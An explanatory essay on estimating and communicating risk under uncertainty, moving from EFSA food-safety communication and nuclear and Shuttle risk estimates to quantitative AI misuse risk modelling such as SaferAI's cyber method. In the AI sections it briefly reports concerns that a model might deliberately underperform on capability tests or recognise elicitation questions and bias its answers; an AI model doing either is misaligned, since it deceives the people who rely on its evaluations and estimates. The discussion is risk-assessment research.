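Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that the public will stop believing them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a verbal warning that the true value could be somewhat higher or lower.

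People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Verbal warnings caused most of the decline, while numerical ranges had little or no effect on trust in the source. These results contradict the common assumption that vague words protect an agency's reputation better than numbers. However, the experiments measured reactions to a single text about official statistics, so they do not show what would happen if a food agency told parents every month that it was 80% certain about a chemical.

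EFSA's own research is weaker evidence but involved its actual readers. In 2016 it commissioned five focus groups with 39 people from EU institutions, national authorities, industry, campaign groups and the public. In a 2017 online survey, which was offered in six languages and received more than 1,900 responses, 96% of respondents considered information about uncertainty at least helpful. Most focus group participants' confidence in EFSA did not change, though unclear statements reduced it for some.

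The public wanted numbers at least as much as the professionals did. In the survey, 45% of the public and media group found a numerical probability the most helpful statement, and 35% preferred a verbal one. In the industry group, 35% preferred the numerical probability and 46% the verbal statement. Some professionals said they chose what they thought would suit the public. The result is tentative because EFSA and national food authorities promoted the survey through their own channels, and the mix of professions differed between languages.

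The focus groups also disliked some formats that assessors find convenient. Everyone in the public group misread the plus and minus signs in an uncertainty table, like the one for melamine, as cancelling each other out. Five of its seven members preferred "about an 80% chance", and none chose a range of probabilities. EFSA nevertheless advises against "about" and recommends the range. This is defensible because people can misunderstand a phrase they prefer, but EFSA did not test whether they understood the range any better.

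### Why "cannot be excluded" informs no one

Scientific opinions often state that a risk "cannot be excluded". The phrase is true of any probability above zero, as is the CDC's claim that studies "have not ruled out" a link between vaccines and autism. A worried reader may take it as a warning and a manufacturer may take it as reassurance, because the wording is consistent with both.

*Reporting uncertainty analysis* does not mention the phrase, but its rules mostly rule it out. Assessors who think the probability is small should give a number or a range, such as "less than 5%", and those who can't narrow the probability at all must report the result as inconclusive. The phrase is also a poor choice for describing a source of uncertainty that assessors could not quantify, because EFSA forbids words that imply a likelihood for such sources, and many readers will take the phrase to mean "possible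 but unlikely".

Some assessors use the phrase because the law requires them to say whether a product is safe and they don't want to claim certainty. An agreed threshold works better. If decision-makers have said that 95% certainty is enough, assessors can answer "safe" when they reach it and "cannot conclude" when they don't, and record the actual probability in the body of the report.

### From a probability to a decision

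Decision-makers should set the probability threshold for action, because it depends on how they value the possible losses. Suppose a ban on a product would cost €10 million. If the product is harmful and stays on sale, it will cause €100 million in damage, all of which a ban would prevent. If assessors give a 5% probability that the product is harmful, the expected cost without a ban is €5 million, so an official who minimises expected cost would leave it on sale. The ban becomes worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 10%, which is the cost of the ban divided by the damage it would prevent.

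A more cautious minister might want a ban whenever the probability exceeds 2%. By the same calculation, this minister would be valuing the damage at €500 million (10 ÷ 0.02 = 500). There may be good reasons for this, for instance if the victims would be children. But the choice between €100 million and €500 million is the minister's to make, and toxicologists would be making it instead if they decided that 2% was "of concern".

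The official can also pay for more research before deciding. Perfect information would reveal for certain whether the product is harmful. There is a 5% chance that it would, in which case the official would impose the ban at a cost of €10 million. Otherwise nothing would need to be spent. The expected cost falls to €0.5 million, compared with €5 million without the information, so perfect information is worth €4.5 million. In general, if the ban costs C, the damage is L and the probability of harm is p, its value is:

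the smaller of C and p × L, minus p × C

| Probability of harm | Choice without more research | Expected cost (€ million) | Expected cost with perfect information (€ million) | Value of perfect information (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No ban | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5% | No ban | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% | Either | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 20% | Ban | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 50% | Ban | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% | Ban | 10 | 9 | 1 |

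Information is worth most at the 10% threshold, where the official is least sure what to do. It is worth less at 50%, although the scientific uncertainty is greatest there, because the ban is already clearly the better choice.

Real studies are imperfect, so they are worth less than a perfect one. Suppose a study detects harm 90% of the time when the product is harmful and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is not. If the probability of harm was 5% before the study, a positive result raises it to 32%, and the official imposes the ban. A negative result lowers it to 0.6%. The expected cost with the study is €1.9 million, so the study is worth up to €3.1 million.

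A weaker study might detect real harm 60% of the time and report harm 40% of the time when there is none. A positive result would then raise the probability of harm only to about 7%, still below the threshold. The official would leave the product on sale whatever the study found, so the study would have no value for this decision, even if it were cheap and scientifically interesting.

Waiting for the better study reduces its value, because some of the harm would occur before the ban. If the damage would build up evenly over ten years, a study that takes one year is worth €2.65 million instead of €3.1 million, and one that takes five years is worth only €0.85 million.

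## How past assessments compared with outcomes

A rule such as "ban the product if the probability of harm exceeds 10%" works only if the assessors' probabilities are roughly right. In the few fields where people could compare stated uncertainties with later results, the uncertainties were usually too small. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear reactors, spacecraft and physics, because hardly anyone finds out whether an assessment of a chemical was correct.

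### The Reactor Safety Study

When American officials studied large reactor accidents in 1957, they estimated the worst damage but thought it impossible to estimate the probability. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400, which estimated both. No commercial light-water reactor, the type the study covered, had ever suffered a core melt, so the analysts had to calculate the probability of one by combining the probabilities of the failures that could lead to it.

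They used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows the ways it could develop, depending on which safety systems work. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100. The core then melts by this route once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the routes gives the total rate. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that total as one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors would have one core melt every 200 years on average.

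The calculated core-melt rate, one in 20,000 reactor-years, was too low to check against operating experience. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. Even if the true rate had been one in 100 reactor-years, 200 times the calculated rate, they would have had a 5% chance of running that long without a melt.

The NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) approved of the method but concluded that the error bounds were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not say by how much, or whether the central estimate was too high or too low. The study's analysts had made some cautious assumptions and had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident. But they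 had too little data, used some wrong statistical methods and did not deal adequately with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once.

Common causes of failure can greatly increase risk. If two backup pumps each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, both fail one time in 10,000. But if one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, both fail about one time in 1,000. An analyst who overlooks the shared cause will underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about ten, no matter how good the data on single pumps are.

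The nuclear industry disputed the review, but more over the central estimate than the error bounds. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by the consultancy Science Applications, Inc., argued that WASH-1400's average was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small. Erdmann, Leverenz and Lellouche (1981), in *WASH-1400*, also argued for wider ranges than those in the original study. For early deaths, the original ranges were a factor of 4 on the number and a factor of 5 on the probability.

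### Counting the accidents

In March 1979, six months after the review, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A reactor at Chernobyl followed in 1986, and three at Fukushima in 2011. The accident rate since then depends on what one counts. The first row of the table uses figures from Benjamin and colleagues, and the other rows use figures from *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016).

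| What is counted | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate | Multiple of WASH-1400's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core melts worldwide, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Core damage worldwide, with each Fukushima reactor separate and an earlier American accident added | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,600 | 8 |
| A broader list, including early and experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 15 |
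| Only boiling-water reactors with containments of the Fukushima type or its successor | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 | 32 |
| Only American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 5 |

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was 4 to 10 times the calculated risk. They base the upper figure on the two accidents in about the first 4,000 reactor-years, but ending a count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher than it was.

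Siu and three colleagues object to using any of these rates for regulation. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that all reactors are alike and never change. WASH-1400 did not cover Chernobyl's design, and American operators made many changes after Three Mile Island. Recent estimates for individual American plants range from one core-damage accident in 250,000 reactor-years to one in 10,000, so an average is a poor guide to any one plant. The objection is sound, although all four work at the NRC and one of its commissioners started their project to answer critics after Fukushima.

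It also makes the American row the fairest test of WASH-1400, but that row contains only one accident, which is very little evidence. If the study's rate was right, there was a 17% chance of at least one core melt in 3,840 reactor-years, so Three Mile Island does not refute it. If the rate was 12 times lower, as Science Applications thought, the chance was only 1.6%. Siu and colleagues use the American record to calculate a 90% range of about one in 100,000 to one in 1,250 reactor-years, which includes WASH-1400's figure.

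More years of operation would not soon settle what the accident rate is. One hundred reactors would have an 82% chance of running for 40 years without an accident if the rate were one per 20,000 reactor-years, and a 45% chance if it were one per 5,000. The record therefore gives weak grounds for calling the central estimate too low. The case that the error bounds were too narrow rests mainly on problems the reviewers found in the calculations.

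### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle flew often enough to allow a clearer comparison between risk estimates and outcomes. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, on the 25th Shuttle flight, the physicist Richard Feynman examined the risk estimates for the presidential commission on the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, quotes a NASA director who remembered the official figure as 1 in 10,000.

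The managers had evidence against such numbers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that careful selection and inspection might bring the rate for a mature rocket below 1 in 100, but each Shuttle launch used two. NASA officials disregarded this record because those rockets had carried no crew, and argued that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

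They also misread warnings from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, in one case through a third of the seal's radius. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because a seal in a test had failed only when cut through a full radius. Feynman replied that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion showed that nobody fully understood the seals.

NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. That average is close to the engineers' estimate, but the risk changed greatly over time. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculated the risk at each stage using NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights. Benjamin and colleagues give Hamlin's result for the first flight as 1 in 12. A 2011 press report reproduced on collectSPACE, a site for space enthusiasts, gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of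 the next 16. By these figures, even the engineers were about ten times too optimistic for the early flights.

Retrospective estimates are uncertain too. If the odds in the press report are right, NASA had only a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger accident. Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective estimates of the early risk are somewhat too high.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell during the Shuttle's first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after the two accidents exposed those causes. It also rose at least once, when NASA changed how it applied foam to the fuel tank and more debris struck the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that increase at about 80%. A limited study in 1998 estimated the risk at 1 in 234, and debris damage destroyed Columbia five years later.

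To measure how much analysts had been missing, Benjamin and colleagues removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents. They concluded that the risk just before the Challenger flight was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have found. They also compared the total risk of uncrewed rockets with the risk from known causes. The total was about ten times as high at the start of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz programme and about three times as high for the American Atlas. There was almost no difference for Delta, which used improved parts from an earlier rocket.

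Benjamin and colleagues want analysts to add a margin for unknown risks, larger for new technology than for proven designs. This is better than assuming those risks are zero. But multipliers between one and ten leave a lot of room for judgement, and the split between known and unknown causes was made in hindsight.

### Physical constants

Physicists can check their error estimates more easily than safety analysts can, because they can repeat their measurements, and later instruments are often precise enough to show how wrong the earlier results were. *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) used this to check the stated errors of historical measurements and recommended values, and found that the errors were consistently too small.

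One measure was a "surprise index", the share of new results that differ from the earlier result by more than 2.3 times the earlier standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the new measurement is much more precise, the index should be about 2%. One surprise involved the speed of light. In 1941, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,776 km per second, with a stated error of 4. The modern value is about 16 km per second higher, four times the stated error.

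Repeating a measurement reduces random error, but not error from a fault that affects every repetition, such as a badly calibrated instrument. Physicists have to judge how large such errors might be, and Henrion and Fischhoff compare these judgments with the overconfidence that psychologists find in other people. Good data and long training evidently do not prevent overconfidence. Assessors who extrapolate from rats to people have less data, and they have no later measurements against which to check their estimates.

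### Several teams, one problem

When nobody can measure the true answer, independent teams can still compare their answers to the same question. If the answers differ by more than the stated uncertainty ranges allow, some of those ranges must be too narrow.

*Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers* (2003), by Igor Linkov and Dmitriy Burmistrov, describes an exercise in which teams working under the International Atomic Energy Agency modelled how radioactive contamination passes into fruit in three scenarios. Where the description of a scenario was unclear, the teams' first predictions differed by a factor of up to ten million. After the teams met several times to discuss their assumptions, the spread fell to a factor of between 10 and 1,000, depending on the scenario.

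Most of the original disagreement came from how the modellers interpreted the problem. Uncertainty about the inputs, which a Monte Carlo simulation captures, accounted for a little over one order of magnitude. A single team could have run thousands of simulations and reported a range that missed nearly all the other teams' answers. The later agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the teams were by then using the same assumptions.

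In ASSURANCE, a European project that ended in the early 2000s, seven teams analysed the risks of the same ammonia store. They gave widely different frequencies for the same accidents, but the teams that used probabilities largely agreed on which accidents mattered most.

### Why most chemical assessments cannot be scored

Suppose a regulator permits a chemical at a level that gives one person in 100,000 cancer over a lifetime of 80 years. In a country of 80 million, that is 800 cases over 80 years, or ten a year. If the country has 500,000 new cancer cases a year, chance alone makes the total vary by about 700 from one year to the next. Nobody could tell from the total whether the chemical caused ten cases a year, 50 or none.

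Tumours may take decades to appear, and everyone is exposed to many chemicals at once, so it is hard to check a chemical's risk assessment against later cases of illness. If the regulator bans the substance, the ban prevents the harm that would have shown whether the assessment was right. A traditional safe dose does not predict how many people will fall ill, so it cannot be compared with a count of patients.

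One outcome would prove little, because events with a stated probability of 5% do sometimes happen. Checking the assessors' calibration requires comparing many stated probabilities with what turned out to be true. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that unless experts state their confidence explicitly, nobody can compare it with experience and know how far to trust them.

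Assessors can still check parts of an assessment. They can compare estimated exposure with measurements in blood or urine, test experts on questions with known answers, and see whether a new assessment's estimate falls within the range an older one gave. For a chemical with good human data, they can estimate the safe dose from animal data alone and compare the result with the dose estimated from the human data.

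Siu and colleagues report that nuclear analysts' early estimates of how often mishaps start were based on expert judgement and were higher than later records showed. For four of five types of safety system, calculated reliability agreed reasonably well with operating experience, and for the fifth there was too little experience to tell. These checks are encouraging about individual parts of the assessments, but they cannot reveal a route to an accident that the analysts left out.

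Auditors can also check whether assessors follow their own guidance. The outside review that counted expressions of uncertainty in EFSA's older opinions provides a baseline from before the present rules. A similar count of opinions since 2018 would show how often panels now give an overall probability. In the nuclear industry, Siu and colleagues found that plant operators typically did not quantify the uncertainty in their recent estimates of core damage. The American standard requires operators only to characterise this uncertainty, so they can comply without giving a range.

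### Finding the weak points

Defenders of these analyses say they are mainly useful for showing what to fix. In one of the reactors that WASH-1400 examined, the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow in only one direction. By the 1978 review, the problem had already been dealt with at the reactors that had it, which was worth doing whether the total risk was one in 20,000 or one in 2,000.

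WASH-1400 also changed ideas about which accidents mattered. Engineers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the analysts found that small leaks and human error could contribute more to the risk. Lewis and colleagues complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and rules did not yet reflect this. The Three Mile Island accident then began with a minor fault and a small leak, which operators misunderstood. Benjamin and colleagues add that poor control-room instruments, which WASH-1400 had not included, were a main reason the accident got worse.

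Comparisons can be more reliable than totals because some errors cancel. Suppose an operator calculates that a change to a plant would raise the yearly chance of core damage from 50 in a million to 51 in a million. If the model understates every risk fourfold, the real figures are 200 and 204 in a million, and the change still adds 2%. But the absolute increase is then four in a million, so the calculation would mislead the NRC, which treats an increase of up to one in a million as small. The errors also do not cancel if the model leaves out what the operator wants to change.

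Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, defend a similar position for physics. They use the history of speed-of-light measurements to argue that investigating the sources of error is valuable even if it does not produce a number. Their argument supports searching for weak points, but it does not help an official decide whether a reactor is safe enough to license, because that decision depends on the total risk.

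Rankings can also understate important risks. WASH-1400 concluded that fires and earthquakes added very little to the risk. Lewis and colleagues doubted this, and later studies found that both can contribute significantly. An operator who had set priorities by the 1975 ranking would have neglected both hazards.

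## Estimating harm from advanced AI

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories with the most advanced models must work out how a model could lead to serious harm and estimate the size of the risk, roughly as EFSA does for chemicals. The risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Signatories must use "state of the art" methods, but experts have not agreed on what these are. The code does not define them either, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. California's law on advanced AI also does not specify methods, although it defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

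AI companies mostly test what their models can do and add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability. This is closer to hazard identification than to a full risk assessment, because a test score doesn't show how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed or how much damage they would do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with aviation. American rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, a limit that engineers can compare with a calculated risk.

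### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and most of his co-authors work at SaferAI, a non-profit that published its six-step method in December 2025. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to cyber attacks.

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The categories SaferAI started from would give 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine, favouring attacks that are common and realistic and that AI seemed likely to make worse.
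2. Divide each scenario into parts. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The probability is divided again into the steps an attacker must complete, using a standard catalogue of 14 kinds of step.
3. Estimate the harm without AI. The figures come from police, government and security-company data, mostly from before attackers used AI widely, and a specialist reviews them. To test this kind of review, the researchers gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He challenged all three.
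4. Link the parts to test scores. The researchers used two public tests. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind set in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and used the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve as a measure of its ability.
5. Elicit the uplift, meaning the change that comes from having AI's help. For each part, experts assume that a given task is the hardest one the AI can solve, and estimate the new value. They follow the IDEA protocol, with private estimates before and after a discussion. Each estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them.
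6. Simulate. A computer fits a distribution to each estimate and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses the answers of a single expert, so someone who is pessimistic about every part stays pessimistic throughout the run.

As an invented example of how the parts combine, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.02 × $500,000, or $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 10%, the total rises to about $25 million, almost two and a half times as much, even though no single factor rises by more than 50%.

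When the chance that an attack succeeds is estimated by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, errors in those probabilities multiply too. If an attack has five steps and experts give each a 50% chance of success, the estimate for the whole attack is about 3%. If they give each step 60%, the estimate is nearly 8%.

Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but their simulated range covers uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. Suppose the experts knew for certain that an attack costing $10 billion had a 1% chance of happening each year. The average would be $100 million a year, with no uncertainty, although the actual damage would be zero in 99 years out of 100. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, extreme losses need a separate model and that decision-makers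 may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss to an average.

### What the nine models showed

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate uplift, and nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, give a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates, and then revise them. This takes weeks or months, so a language model supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

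Murray and colleagues compared harm without AI to harm at two levels of AI ability. The first was the level of the best systems in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of Cybench and the best result on BountyBench was 12.5%. The second was the level of a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both tests.

At the 2025 level, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Harm from phishing rose most, because AI could already write personalised messages and gather information about victims. Expected harm was higher still with the hypothetical system. No single part of the calculation accounted for the increases across all the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. The ranges generally widened as AI ability increased, as would be expected, since nobody has yet seen what the hypothetical system would do.

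In the human experts' ransomware estimates, more than three-quarters of the simulated values for total harm were below the average, because a minority of very high values pulled it up. An official who saw only the average would not know how much it depended on those high values.

Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's output attributed this to the AI of 2025 misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. That is possible, but part of the fall came from the ranges the model produced. The simulation calculates an average by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then dividing by six. For example, a loss that is most likely $300,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $2 million has an average of $550,000. Lowering the top of the range to $500,000 reduces the average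 to $300,000, even though the most likely value is the same. The language model often produced narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones it had been shown for attacks without AI, so the calculated harm could fall even where the most likely value hadn't.

The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave the same answer for every level of AI ability, and another gave a value that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently because they ignored that figure. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they knew they were outliers. The correlation between width and distance varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This does not test calibration, because an outlier may be right. SaferAI's method includes simple calibration exercises for the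 experts, but Murray and colleagues report no calibration scores.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks defenders should prepare for first. But if human experts estimated one scenario and a language model estimated the other, the difference between estimators could be larger than the difference in risk.

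### Language models as stand-in experts

For the eight scenarios without human estimates, SaferAI obtained estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that set the 2025 level on Cybench. The researchers assigned it five invented professional roles, such as a specialist who simulates attacks to test companies' security. It answered once in each role, because a second round had not improved the results in earlier trials. One human expert checked all the answers for implausible values.

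In the ransomware scenario, which has estimates from both human experts and the language model, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%, of the human figure. The actual gap was smaller, but in places the increase in total harm estimated by the experts was still more than ten times the model's estimate. Agreement on single probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the totals in the other eight scenarios are right.

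The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, as expected from a single model given five different sets of instructions. If they share a mistake, the combined range is too narrow. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less harm from an AI system that could solve harder tasks. According to their instructions, such a system could also solve all the easier tasks, so at least some of these estimates were probably errors. Murray and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the language model's judgment of the tasks' difficulty was more accurate than their ranking.

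Jackson and colleagues also warn that the language models making the estimates are the same kind of system as the one whose danger they estimate. A more capable model might recognise what the questions are for and bias its answers. They still don't want to rule out using language models, because few people know both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well, and their time is expensive. But agreement with nine people is a poor standard without evidence that they are well calibrated. In SaferAI's earlier tests, the language model agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts, but that doesn't show that this group was the better one. Questions with known answers, like the seed questions in Cooke's method, would be a fairer test of both the model and the experts.

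### Estimates for epidemics and computer worms

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, takes a simpler approach, in which its researchers assume that AI reaches a stated level of ability and estimate how much a particular risk would rise. According to Murray and colleagues, Luca Righetti assumed in one estimate that AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering students to make a virus as complex as influenza. Under conditions like this, the Centre estimates that the annual probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, or from once in 1,000 years to once in about 170.

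A conditional estimate like this separates questions that need different evidence. Researchers can run a laboratory trial to measure how much AI helps novices, but they have to use past cases and judgement to estimate how many people would want to start an epidemic.

An official still has to combine the two conditional estimates before acting on them. If the official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will meet the condition this year, the probability of an epidemic is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.6%, or 0.2%. Quoting the 0.6% alone would leave out the assumption that AI meets the condition.

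The Centre's 2026 survey was about computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from one machine to another. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of a very costly attack roughly tripled when they took AI into account. How much this adds to the expected loss depends on the starting probability. For an attack costing $100 billion, a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% a year adds $200 million to the expected annual loss, while a rise from 10% to 30% adds $20 billion.

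### Broad bands and Bayesian networks

In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a way to adapt the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors search systematically through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than choosing a few scenarios. They trace possible paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Murray and colleagues think this could leave assessors with an overwhelming number of scenarios, but it is less likely to miss an unfamiliar one than SaferAI's method, which favours attacks that have happened before.

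Wisakanto and colleagues use probability bands that span orders of magnitude, and combine them with levels of severity in a ten-level matrix. To choose a band, assessors can multiply three probabilities:

probability of harm = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying 50%, 10% and 2% gives 0.1%. Broad risk bands suit weak evidence, but they make improvement hard to see, because a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band.

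Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with a proposal that some of them made in early 2026. Both use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that influence it. SaferAI uses them for separate attacks, while the 2026 proposal would put attackers, defences and AI capabilities in a single network and calculate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat exceeds a limit. Exceeding that limit could lead to an audit or a delay in releasing the AI model.

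Networks are useful mainly because they can represent shared causes. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think an AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. If it is good, each step has an 80% chance of success, and if it is bad, each has a 20% chance. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and an analyst who treated the steps as independent would multiply 50% by itself five times and get about 3%. But all five steps depend on the same AI's hacking ability. A good hacker would complete the attack 33% of the time and a bad one almost never, and averaging the two gives the correct probability of about 16%.

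SaferAI reduces this error by asking for every probability at a stated test score, but the error remains if the test is misleading. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately performs badly, the estimates for every step will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would matter more than any other quantity in their models if they added it.

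Networks become unwieldy as they grow. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no questions needs a table with 1,024 rows, and nobody has data for most rows. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

### What carries over from other industries

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several of its writers helped develop the methods it covers, so it isn't an independent review, though it discusses the methods' weaknesses frankly.

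Dividing a scenario into steps works for AI misuse much as it did for reactors in WASH-1400. It lets specialists answer questions they know something about, and it shows defenders which steps hold attackers back. Structured elicitation can also be used for AI, since the method doesn't depend on the subject. Explicit ranges show where the experts disagree. In SaferAI's ransomware study, they disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities, so better data on the first two might be the most useful. Part of that difference, however, arises because probabilities have an upper limit of 100%.

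Listing what could go wrong is much harder for a general-purpose AI system than for a reactor. Engineers know what each part of a reactor is for, but a general-purpose AI system has no fixed list of uses. Jackson and colleagues say that many current estimates may work as lower bounds because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. That would make them unsuitable for showing that a system is safe enough to release. SaferAI's figures may not even be lower bounds, because SaferAI assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous capabilities and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up.

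In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. An engineer can show from a design that a particular failure can't happen under stated conditions. AI developers can rarely offer such a guarantee, because they train their models on data and don't specify the internal workings. Better estimates won't remove this difference. For now, risk assessments for AI have to rely more heavily on probabilities than those in industries that understand their risks much better.

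Attackers and defenders also adapt to each other, whereas a pump doesn't change when an operator installs a backup. If AI doubled the success rate of ransomware, more criminals might take it up, and companies might spend more on security. SaferAI's models include neither response. For any given expert and level of AI, the number of attackers and the success rate vary independently, although Murray and colleagues accept that a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers. Adding every such link would take a lot of work, since experts would have to judge how strongly each pair of quantities is related, and ten quantities have 45 possible pairs.

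Even a good risk model can soon be out of date because AI changes so quickly. An elicitation that takes two months may describe AI systems that developers have already replaced. SaferAI's mapping from test scores to harm is meant to help by letting analysts enter a new system's score without asking the experts again. The mapping works only until AI solves all the test tasks, and only if attackers and defenders behave as the experts assumed. The workshop participants generally thought that revising on a fixed schedule was not enough, and that a significant event, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision.

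The estimates are also hard to check against events. The catastrophes haven't happened. Ordinary cyber attacks have, but AI ability and the number of attacks are both changing, so a rise in attacks doesn't show how much AI contributed. Attackers who don't use AI could serve as a comparison, but they will become harder to find. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before trials of AI's help to attackers and then compare them with the results. Security companies could also check a prediction from their ransomware work, that each criminal group should carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data once AI can solve all of BountyBench.

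Until such checks exist, Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage but both predict that one safeguard would prevent more harm than another, which may be all a company needs to know to choose between the safeguards.

### Asking about the outcome directly

Some critics doubt that the steps are worth modelling at all. They would instead describe an AI system in detail to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage it will cause each year. These experts can allow for factors that SaferAI leaves out, such as criminals moving into profitable kinds of attack or governments intervening when losses become very large. Misjudging a few such factors could easily affect the estimate more than an error in the probability of any one step.

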